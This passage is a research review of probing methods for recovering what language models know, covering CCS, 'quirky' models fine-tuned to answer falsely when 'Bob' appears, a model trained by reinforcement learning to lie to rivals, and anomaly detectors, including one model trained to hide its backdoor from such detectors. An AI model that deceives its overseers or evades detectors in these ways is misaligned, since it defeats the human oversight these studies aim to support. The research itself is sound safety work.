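Balance also matters for CCS, which *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed can fail when the correct answers to the training questions are unbalanced. A simplified case suggests one reason. Suppose the activations of true texts sit at +1 along some direction and those of false texts at −1, and that "yes" is the right answer to a share q of the questions. Among the texts ending in "yes", the variance along this direction is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when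 q is 0.5 but only 0.36 when q is 0.9. Normalization removes the average and leaves only this variance, so truth becomes less prominent relative to everything else that varies between texts.

The results also vary widely between models. T5 alone accounts for more than 60% of the total improvement over calibrated prompting, and without it the average share of the gap recovered falls from 24% to 13%. A label-free probe is also most useful on T5, because the model's own answers are barely better than chance while a classifier trained on its activations reaches 85% accuracy. On RoBERTa, CCS does worse than calibrated prompting.

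The ratio is undefined for T0 because the floor equals the skyline. T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, so its zero-shot answers drew on far more labelled data than the 600 questions given to the oracle. Burns and colleagues reasonably leave it out of their averages. Still, the T0 row shows that CCS can lose information that the model's answers contain. Training one CCS probe on all ten datasets raised its score on T0 from 77.6% to 84.8%, which is still well below T0's zero-shot score.

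The other models were also trained on some labels. UnifiedQA's training data included one of the ten datasets, and Burns and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on labelled examples of a related task so that zero-shot prompting would work. CCS is unsupervised only in the sense that its probe is trained without labels.

Sampling error is a smaller concern than the choice of models. Burns and colleagues estimate a standard error of at most 0.8 points for the averages, based on 3,800 test questions. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap recovered is about 12% to 37%. Results for individual models range from −14% to 49%, so using five other models could easily have changed the average more than using other questions would have.

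### Random probes as a floor

Burns and colleagues did not report how well an untrained probe does. Later experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J tested randomly initialised CCS probes before any training. On some of the easier datasets, these probes averaged 75% accuracy.

Most of that comes from choosing the reading on the test set. If a random direction classifies 80% of the questions correctly, the opposite direction classifies 20% correctly, and both are equally likely to be drawn. The average over random directions would therefore be 50% if the reading were fixed in advance. When the evaluator always keeps the better reading, the 20% becomes 80% and the average rises above 50%.

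Choosing whichever of a probe's two possible labelings scores higher adds little accuracy if its outputs are unrelated to the answers. A probe that guesses independently on 400 test questions would average about 52% after this choice. A random direction that scores 75% must therefore be correlated with truth, positively or negatively. High scores from random directions indicate that the difference between true and false texts affects a large part of the activations. That is encouraging for label-free methods, but it also means that much of CCS's gain over 50% requires no search.

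CCS still did better than random probes. In one comparison it reached about 95% accuracy and random probes reached 75%, so CCS made about a fifth as many errors. The training improves accuracy, though by less than a comparison with chance suggests.

A related experiment tested whether CCS finds a unique truth direction. The experimenters trained one probe, then a second whose θ had to be perpendicular to the first's, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 probes. For UnifiedQA, removing the first direction from the activations lowered CCS's accuracy from 92% to 91%.

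If being true raises 20 activations at once, each of them alone can separate true texts from false ones, and all 20 classifiers may give nearly the same answers, so finding 20 classifiers doesn't mean that the model has 20 separate notions of truth. Removing the single direction from the average false text to the average true text reduced both CCS and the supervised probe to about chance. The information was mostly along that direction, and CCS had found another that was only correlated with it.

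This is harmless for classifying similar questions. It matters more if researchers want to remove truth information from a model or apply the probe to unfamiliar questions, where directions that agreed on the original datasets might disagree. High accuracy on those datasets isn't enough to determine which direction to trust.

The experimenters also checked how well CCS met its own objective on new questions. A probe that ignores the text and outputs the same p every time has a loss of p² + (2p − 1)², which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. On some test sets, trained CCS probes had a higher loss than this constant probe.

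The probes were still often accurate, because the answer depends only on which of the two probabilities is larger. Suppose a probe assigns 0.99 to the true text and 0.6 to the false one. Its loss is about 0.71 because it classifies both texts as true, but it still picks the right answer. CCS was supposed to work by finding a feature that behaves like truth, with one text in each pair true and the other false, so a probe that regularly classifies both as true is accurate for some other reason.

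The clearest case of CCS missing available information was in GPT-J. When the experimenters added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS on the last layer did much worse, while the supervised probe was unaffected. Without the supervised score, one might conclude that the remark had erased the truth information from that layer. Running CCS on activations from eight layers earlier recovered part of the lost performance.

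### Keeping only the datasets with a high skyline

These follow-up experiments used a dataset with a given model only if a supervised probe on the model's last layer reached at least 90% accuracy. A low CCS score is therefore unlikely to be due to missing information.

But the filter also changes what the other results mean. Where even a simple linear classifier gets 90% of questions right, true and false texts must be well separated, so it is not surprising that random directions do well and that many perpendicular ones work. The same may not hold where the classifier gets only 75% right. GPT-J's labelled probe averaged only 78.1% over the original ten datasets, so the filter must have removed several of them.

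The random probes' 75% and CCS's 71.2% in the 2022 table are averages over different datasets, so comparing them does not show that CCS is worse than random. Calculating the gap recovered from a random floor for the 2022 table would require running random probes on all of its models and datasets. On the filtered datasets, a random floor of 75% would leave 15 to 25 points of headroom, compared with 40 to 50 above chance.

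The filter also needs labels, so someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer can't check whether a supervised probe would reach 90%. Results on the filtered datasets therefore describe how CCS behaves under a condition that its users can't verify.

### How much the contrast pairs contribute

Simpler methods that use the same contrast pairs come close to CCS's accuracy without its two losses, the most distinctive part of CCS. Burns and colleagues tested two of these methods on the normalized differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). Principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which the differences vary most, averaged 70.1% accuracy. A search for a direction that splits the differences into two tight clusters averaged 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

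If principal component analysis is the floor, CCS recovers 1.1 of the remaining 13.6 points, or 8%. That advantage is uncertain because each score has a standard error of up to 0.8 points. On RoBERTa, principal component analysis scored 65.7%, higher than both CCS and calibrated prompting.

Most of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search seems to come from the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair differ only in the answer, so subtracting one text's representation from the other's cancels most of what the model represents about the question, and the normalization removes the average effect of the answer word. Truth is one of the few things left that vary from pair to pair, so any method that looks for the largest remaining variation has a good chance of finding it.

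The simpler methods also reward consistency, although they contain no explicit term for it. Write u for θ · φ̃(x⁺) and v for θ · φ̃(x⁻). Both have an average of zero after normalization, so

Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv].

The first two terms are large when the probe's raw scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the variance when u and v have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Principal component analysis maximises this sum over all θ of a fixed length, so it tends to pick much the same directions as CCS.

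Fry, Fallows and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, using a different loss with an adjustable setting. One value of that setting produced a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS. Another value gave higher test accuracy, though this finding is tentative.

CCS and the simpler methods all score 12 to 14 points below the probe trained with labels, so small changes to the loss have done little to improve label-free probes. Better contrast pairs, or activations from another layer, might help more.

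### Labelled probes that fail on "not"

The labelled probe has so far served as a good estimate of what the activations contain, but it was trained and tested on the same datasets, so its score is little evidence of how well it would work on other kinds of statement. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested how well labelled probes work after a very small change to the statements, the addition of the word "not".

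Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, using true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell had collected on topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were small neural networks, more flexible than a linear probe. When trained on the other topics and tested on scientific facts, they scored 81 to 83%, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

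A score this far below chance suggests that the probes partly ignored the negation. A probe that ignored it completely would classify a negated statement as true whenever the original was true, and would score about 18%. If Levinstein and Herrmann had chosen whichever reading scored better on the test set, as Burns and colleagues did for CCS, the score would have been 63% instead of 37%. Choosing the reading this way can therefore make a systematically wrong probe look moderately good.

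More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training set, but the probes still scored only 53 to 60% on the negated facts. These scores are favourable because they trained ten probes for each condition and kept the most accurate one.

The result limits what we can learn about truth from a supervised skyline. A probe that has learned "true and contains no negation" scores well on a test set without negations, and would make a label-free method look poor by comparison even if that method had found something closer to truth. A probe trained on a wide range of negated statements would probably do better, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge.

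They argue, however, that the problem is more fundamental. To train a probe, people need statements whose truth they can judge with confidence. On such statements, truth nearly always coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most people. To separate truth from these properties, the labels would have to cover contested or unknown statements, which people can't label.

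CCS needs no labels, so it avoids this restriction on the data, but it can learn a property other than truth. It requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and many properties satisfy that. For any claim A, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, and A could be "this statement is true and commonly believed". More logical constraints would rule out some alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no set of them would single out truth. Researchers have since built datasets on which CCS reliably learns a feature unrelated to truth.

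Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The probes met the objective almost perfectly, with losses between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50 to 57% accurate. On two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. On the last layer, for example, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without "not" and 0.04 to statements with it. Half the statements in each group were true, so detecting negation predicts truth no better than guessing.

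The normalization is meant to keep the probe from detecting negation instead of truth. For a linear probe, it largely succeeds on the training data. Both groups have the same average score before σ, so the probe can't put one group entirely above the threshold and the other entirely below. The published figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can pick up differences other than the average. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the variants they tried, but negation detection is stronger evidence against these more flexible CCS probes than against the linear ones in the 2022 table.

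Detectors trained with labels remain fragile. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses in which models played characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that detectors based on activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but did much worse on models trained to lie.

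### What misleading prompts do to the gap

Burns and colleagues presented CCS as a proof of concept. They claimed that a probe can find answers in a model's activations without labels and without relying on the model's outputs, and they left the remaining gap to logistic regression for future work. Much of that claim holds despite the criticisms. CCS beat calibrated prompting on four of the five models in the average, and the alternatives that nearly match it also use no labels.

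They also found that a probe trained on one dataset often works on others. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than CCS probes trained on each dataset separately. This makes it unlikely that CCS was exploiting a different quirk in each dataset. It is weaker evidence that a trained probe can detect truth on new datasets without adjustment, because the activations were normalized separately for each dataset, and accuracy was computed using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs scored higher on each test set.

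In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa without the extra fine-tuning and put the answer in the middle of the text, where the model's final output should reveal little about it. Calibrated zero-shot prompting got 71.6% on the Amazon reviews, and CCS got 93.7%. They report no random-probe score for this test, and sentiment is an easy task, so a random probe might also have achieved some of the 22-point gain. The result still shows that activations can hold an answer that the output reveals poorly.

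In the experiment closest to the purpose of CCS, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, and that of the labelled probe stayed at about 90%.

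The share of the gap recovered on UnifiedQA rose from 18% to 67%, mostly because the floor dropped. The higher ratio fairly describes the benefit here, since a label-free probe is more valuable when the model's answers are less reliable.

The absurd examples hardly affected the other models. Averaged over the five models, calibrated prompting lost 1.8 points and CCS stayed at 71.2%. GPT-J and RoBERTa even answered slightly better after the absurd examples. The result on UnifiedQA also depended on which activations CCS used. Burns and colleagues normally used activations from the encoder, the part that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as with prompting.

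The prefix may not have worked by making the model imitate falsehoods. A prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the unusual text itself may have disrupted UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues did not test models that mislead on purpose, because they knew of no suitable set-up. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) provided one by training models to give untruthful answers in certain contexts.

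## Recovering the truth from models trained to answer falsely

Burns and colleagues put absurd examples before their questions, but these misled only one of their models. Mallen and colleagues got wrong answers more reliably by training models to give them. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), they wrote 12 datasets of questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer as accurately as it can when the prompt contains the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. The rule is meant to make the model's errors systematic, like those of a model that has learned to tell people what they mistakenly believe.

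In the addition dataset, for example, the prompt contains a sum and a name, and the model replies "True" or "False". Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct result, so 12 + 14 makes 36. With Alice in the prompt, the model should accept 26 and reject 36, and with Bob it should do the opposite. With either name, it should reject 57. Other datasets cover city populations, the sentiment of texts and science questions. Each question also has a difficulty score. In the population dataset, questions about smaller cities count as harder.

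### Is the correct answer still in the activations?

A model that answers falsely when the prompt contains "Bob" may still represent the correct answer, or it may compute only Bob's answer, in which case no probe could recover the truth.

Mallen and colleagues checked this by training a probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.862. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.867. Changing the name reverses many of the model's answers but hardly affects how well a linear probe can identify the correct ones.

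If a method works with Alice and fails with Bob, it therefore missed available information, unless the supervised probe learned the task from its labels. That is a real possibility for sentiment, where a few emotional words can help a lot in predicting the label. It is much less plausible for addition, because a linear probe would have trouble checking a sum from the digits alone.

To calculate the gap recovered, Mallen and colleagues used two other reference probes. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's labels, which learns to predict the model's output and is right only where Bob's rule happens to give the correct answer. The ceiling is a probe trained on Alice's labels. A method that recovers none of the gap does no better than using Bob's answers, and one that recovers all of it does as well as a probe on a model that answers truthfully. Bob's probe is a better floor than chance because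 anyone using a quirky model can get Bob's answers without a probe.

### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

In practice, people would have labels for questions they can check, and would want answers to questions they can't. The key test imitates this by training a probe on Alice's easy questions and testing it on Bob's hard ones. The probe has to work on harder questions and on a model that now answers falsely.

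The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, the kind of supervised probe that Burns and colleagues had used as their upper bound. It recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed, and 75% when the questions also became harder. CCS and the principal-component method each recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions. CCS trains a probe to label one half of each contrast pair true and the other false, while the principal-component method uses the direction along which the pairs differ most.

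The labelled probe here uses only labels that people could plausibly supply, unlike the one in the CCS experiments. It is therefore a practical alternative to CCS as well as a reference point, and it is clearly the better choice on this test.

Unsupervised methods need no labels, so they can also train on hard questions and on Bob's contexts. This removes the shift between training and testing, which should give them an advantage. Mallen and colleagues tested this by training them on all the data, but the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the principal-component method. They concluded that being unsupervised gave no direct benefit.

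A likely explanation is that the extra data added other differences for the methods to find. In Alice's contexts, the true answer is also the one the model is about to give. Once Bob's contexts are included, these become two separate properties. Each holds for exactly one half of every contrast pair, so the CCS objective doesn't favor truth over the model's upcoming answer. The names and difficulty levels add further variation unrelated to truth.

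Still, Mallen and colleagues found that their probes rarely learned to mimic the model's false output. This is reassuring because a probe that did so would systematically confirm the model's errors, whereas one that had picked up an unrelated property would not. The gap recovered alone can't distinguish these two failures, since both can score near the floor.

### Why the scores are averaged before dividing

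The floor and ceiling for one dataset, *authors*, were both about 0.64, so there was almost no gap to recover. Some of the ratios calculated for it were as low as −23.8. If the ceiling were 0.001 above the floor, for example, a probe that scored 0.024 below the floor would have a ratio of about −24, even though such a small difference would normally be unimportant.

This is the instability that the variance formula predicts when the headroom is close to zero, and it can make an average misleading. Suppose a method recovers 75% of the gap on eleven datasets and −2,380% on the twelfth. The mean of the twelve ratios is about −130%, which isn't close to any of them.

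Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROC scores first and divided afterwards. If dataset i has floor fᵢ, method score mᵢ and ceiling cᵢ, the result is

G = Σ(mᵢ − fᵢ) / Σ(cᵢ − fᵢ).

Writing hᵢ for the headroom cᵢ − fᵢ and Gᵢ for the gap recovered on dataset i, this equals

G = Σ hᵢGᵢ / Σ hᵢ.

It is still an average of the separate ratios, but weighted by headroom. If the eleven ordinary datasets in the example each have a headroom of 0.2 and the twelfth has 0.001, the weighted average is 74%.

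The drawback is that datasets with a large headroom dominate the overall ratio. A method could do badly on several datasets where Bob's rule is nearly right and still score well.

A missing gap can also mean that the experiment failed. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later fine-tuned newer models on the same datasets. On the *authors* dataset, these models began to overfit before they had learned to answer very differently for Bob-like names, so the group dropped that dataset from its analysis. If a model gives the same answers for both names, there are no false answers on which to test a probe.

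### When a truth probe comes out backwards

Mallen and colleagues pointed out a basic weakness in training only on Alice's contexts. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same there, so a probe could learn either one and still fit the labels. In their experiments on Bob's contexts, probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

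In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which this ambiguity is complete. The prompt gives the model a secret bit. When asked for it, the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which letter comes next.

Reinforcement learning produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on the true bit in conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, far below chance, averaged over three training runs and measured at the last layer. The truth was still recoverable, since a probe trained with correct labels on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

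The 0.006 results from the labels. The true bit and the answer the model should give are identical for allies and opposite for rivals. Training a probe on allies therefore gives the same probe with either label. On rivals, that probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1, so a score of 0.006 for truth means a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe kept nearly all the information, but with the wrong sign for rivals.

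Checking the probe on more conversations with allies would not have revealed this. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B instructed to deceive rivals. Both probes were perfect on conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The reversal doesn't always happen. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Even in the models where the last-layer probe was reversed, a probe trained on allies was perfect at some earlier layer. This fits what Mallen and colleagues saw in the middle layers. They chose the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on any other. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe has learned truth.

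The skyline of 1.000 is less impressive than it looks. The probe behind it trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which nobody would have for a model not yet caught lying. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy carried over from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this by having models work out the bit from a comparison of two quantities. The fully supervised probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma before rising to 1.000, which suggests that it was reading a computed answer. But this Gemma model had only been told to lie, not trained to, and reinforcement learning never produced a model that lied reliably on this version of the game.

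There is also little evidence that the model uses the information this probe detects. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always answered falsely made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers truthful.

### Flagging Bob without examples of Bob

Mallen and colleagues also tried a less ambitious approach, which raises an alarm when the model starts answering like Bob but doesn't try to recover the correct answer. This is an example of mechanistic anomaly detection, which means spotting when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process. The detector is trained only on trusted examples, in this case Alice's easy questions.

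The detector used a probe on each layer, trained to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. It gave each new question an anomaly score based on how unusual the set of probe outputs was. The best version separated Alice's hard questions from Bob's with an average AUROC of about 0.95.

One standard way to compute such a score is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average of the trusted examples and Σ is their covariance matrix, the squared distance of a new example x is

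D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

This measures how far x is from the average, relative to how much the trusted examples vary in that direction, so a small difference in a direction where they barely vary can count for more than a large difference in a direction where they vary a lot.

The 0.95 was partly due to an easy clue. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by detecting a different name. EleutherAI made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. It trained the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on twelve other names of each kind. The original method did significantly worse on the new prompts.

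Other detectors did better. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance computed directly on the activations averaged 0.87, and the best detector that also had access to the whole unlabelled test set averaged 0.94. The second detector was almost perfect on most datasets, but neither worked reliably on the science questions or on sentiment.

### The same detectors on another model

EleutherAI had set aside Llama 3.1 8B to check its methods on a fresh model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for both models. For each dataset, the table shows the AUROC of the best detector that judges one example at a time, and whether Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions.

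| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama learned Bob's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Natural language inference | 0.957 | 0.558 | No |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 | No |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 | No |
| Five arithmetic datasets | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |

Outside arithmetic, detection on Llama is mostly close to chance. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* describes Llama as less quirky than Mistral but still "unambiguously quirky", and says the results suggest that models could behave abnormally in important ways without these detectors flagging it.

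The evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. On three of the five non-arithmetic datasets, Llama had not learned to behave abnormally on the test questions, so there was little abnormal behaviour to detect. On sentiment, detection was about as hard on Mistral as on Llama. Population is the only one of the five where Llama had learned Bob's behaviour and detection was much worse than on Mistral. But population is a flawed test. For Alice, the answer to every easy question was "true" and the answer to every hard one was "false", so normal test questions looked different from the training examples. Mistral's detectors worked despite this, but it may have contributed to the failure on Llama.

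High detector scores, like low ones, need careful interpretation. On modular addition, Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule, yet the best detector separated the Bob-like names from the Alice-like ones with an AUROC of 0.999. The model had apparently learned to group the names without learning to answer differently for each group. Detectors also tend to flag Bob's correct answers. The best detector on Mistral scored 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob agree, compared with 0.964 where they disagree. An alarm may therefore indicate that the model is in Bob's mode, but it is weak evidence that a particular answer is false.

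### Looking for a better detector

The natural skyline for anomaly detection would be a classifier trained on labelled examples of both Alice and Bob. It would show whether Llama's activations fail to distinguish the two or the detectors fail to find the difference. Johnston and colleagues took a simpler measurement with the same labels. They compared the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob with the total variance of the activations:

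S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI found lower separation in Llama than in Mistral, which accounts for much of the difference between them.

The two groups can be well separated even when S is low. Both models have 4,096 activations per layer. If these all varied equally and independently, an S of 0.01 would put the two averages more than six standard deviations apart, and a supervised classifier could tell Alice from Bob almost perfectly. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this calculation is only an illustration. But it shows that S describes how hard the task is for detectors that have no labels to identify the relevant direction, and a classifier trained with labels might do far better on the same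 activations.

More elaborate features did not reliably improve detection. EleutherAI tried estimating how much the model's answer depended on each of its internal parts, on the theory that Bob's answers would rely on different parts. According to its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. They did better on a few datasets, including natural language inference on Mistral, where the Mahalanobis distance on activations was close to chance. Sparse autoencoders and another learned transformation of the activations performed about as well as the raw activations. After these results, EleutherAI gave the work lower priority.

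*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If a new input relies on the same internal processing as the trusted ones, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The method worked very well on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. On a model trained to disguise its backdoor from activation-based detectors, it scored 1.000, while four such detectors scored between 0.365 and 0.910. But it takes about 12 seconds per example on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for the others.

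Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect score on the quirky addition model, but this adds little to the earlier results. They used only the names Alice and Bob, and their test questions were no harder than the training ones. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector had already scored 1.000 on addition with harder questions and unfamiliar names, so no method could score higher on that dataset. The population and sentiment datasets on Llama would be a much better test.

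## Test sets where truth is not the most prominent feature

CCS did worse when Mallen and colleagues trained it on a wider range of contexts, probably because the extra data contained other properties that fit its objective as well as truth does. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) created this situation on purpose by planting irrelevant properties in prompts whose answers they knew. The unsupervised probes often learned the planted property, while a probe trained with labels still found the answers.

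### Any yes-or-no property can minimise the CCS loss

Levinstein and Herrmann argued that properties other than truth could meet the CCS objective of confident probabilities that add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every property that divides the questions into two groups can meet it.

Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe that outputs

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

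The consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]², which is zero. The confidence loss is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², which is also zero because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions that have the property. The property could be that "yes" is the right answer, or that the question contains the letter k.

A second theorem shows that, given any trained probe, there is a probe with the same loss for every possible list of answers. Replacing p with 1 − p for both of a question's texts reverses the probe's answer to that question. The two probabilities miss a sum of 1 by the same amount as before, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss can change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that rewards both. The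 total loss is then unchanged, and the same replacement can be made for any set of questions to produce any list of answers.

This problem is more serious than not knowing which of a probe's two outputs means "true", because a few labels are enough to resolve that ambiguity but not to pick out one list of answers from all the possible ones.

The theorems don't determine which probe the training will find. A linear probe can't compute most properties of a question from the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unable to express their arbitrary probes. If truth is more prominent in the activations than anything else, CCS may well find it.

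### Planted words and a character's opinion

In the first experiment, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair ended with the same word.

The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but adding the extra words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The principal-component method and a clustering method had learned to separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. CCS's results depended on the random starting point, and many of the 50 runs separated the two words perfectly. Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss, but that may not help here because a probe for the planted word can have as low a loss as a probe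 for sentiment.

A second experiment used a more natural distraction. Farquhar and colleagues described Alice in the prompt as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this with Chinchilla and T5, but it took several mentions with a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions.

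The labelled probe worked well in all of these experiments. In one, T5 had to identify the topic of a text with a planted word at the end. Every unsupervised method scored around chance, while the labelled probe solved the task, so the activations contained the answer. However, Farquhar and colleagues report the labelled probe's accuracy on its own training examples, which it may have partly memorised.

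In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. It showed her naming the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. An implied opinion is the most worrying kind of distraction for anyone who wants to know what a model believes, because a model trained on human writing probably represents the views of many kinds of people. But the evidence for it is the weakest of the three. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on three other models and found high accuracy throughout.

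### How a shared word can mislead the probe

CCS can learn to detect a word that appears in both texts of a pair. This may seem odd, because its answer depends only on the difference between the two activations, and anything they share should cancel out.

Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations of properties. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value +1 when a text contains "positive" and "Banana", or "negative" and "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The text ending in "positive" is then at +1 for a review with "Banana" and at −1 for a review with "Shed", and the text ending in "negative" has the opposite value in each case.

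A probe along this direction gives opposite outputs to the two texts in every pair, as CCS requires. It classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative. The usual normalization doesn't remove the direction, because half the texts ending in "positive" are at +1 and half are at −1, so their average is already zero.

Alice's opinion may work the same way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes might detect only whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than what she believes.

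### Normalizing each cluster separately

If the distraction divides the data into groups, normalizing each group separately should remove it. In the example, all the "Banana" texts ending in "positive" have the value +1, so subtracting their average leaves zero. Sentiment remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

Laurito and colleagues find the groups without labels. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel truth because one text is true and the other false, but keep the planted word because both texts contain it. They then cluster the averages and normalize each cluster separately before training the probe. The test data get only the usual normalization, so the probe has to work on unclustered activations.

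The table shows their results for film reviews on Mistral-7B. The gap recovered is calculated with chance as the floor and the labelled probe as the skyline.

| Distraction and method | Usual normalization | Cluster normalization | Labelled probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% | 7% → 61% |
| Random words, principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% | 2% → 70% |
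| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% | 17% → 77% |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% | 51% → 54% |

Three of the four rows improve a lot, and the remaining gap to the labelled probe is 8 to 17 points. The principal-component method gains almost nothing when Alice gives her opinion, though it was also less affected to begin with. On Mistral, most CCS probes scored near chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned to predict Alice's opinion. The distraction was stronger on other models, but still weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

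Cluster normalization assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which answer is right. This assumption would fail if the clusters separated enthusiastic reviews from hostile ones. "Positive" would then be the right answer throughout one cluster, and subtracting that cluster's average would also remove the information about which answer is right. Laurito and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

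Cluster normalization also doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes how the model represents truth. In another experiment, Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral whether claims were true, many of them common misconceptions. The principal-component method scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with an instruction to read each claim literally and avoid popular myths. Cluster normalization changed neither score. The labelled probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the activations held about as much linearly readable information either way. The instruction made that information much easier to find without labels, raising the gap recovered from 52% to 94%.

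A method that compares the same input under different instructions has since come closer to its labelled reference. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with labels on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. They recorded how the activations change when only the instruction changes, and removed the main directions of change from the probe. Its AUROC rose to 0.802, compared with 0.805 for the reference, a probe trained with labels on the new question. On a safety task, the repaired probe scored 0.891 and the reference 0.881, so the reference wasn't an upper bound there.

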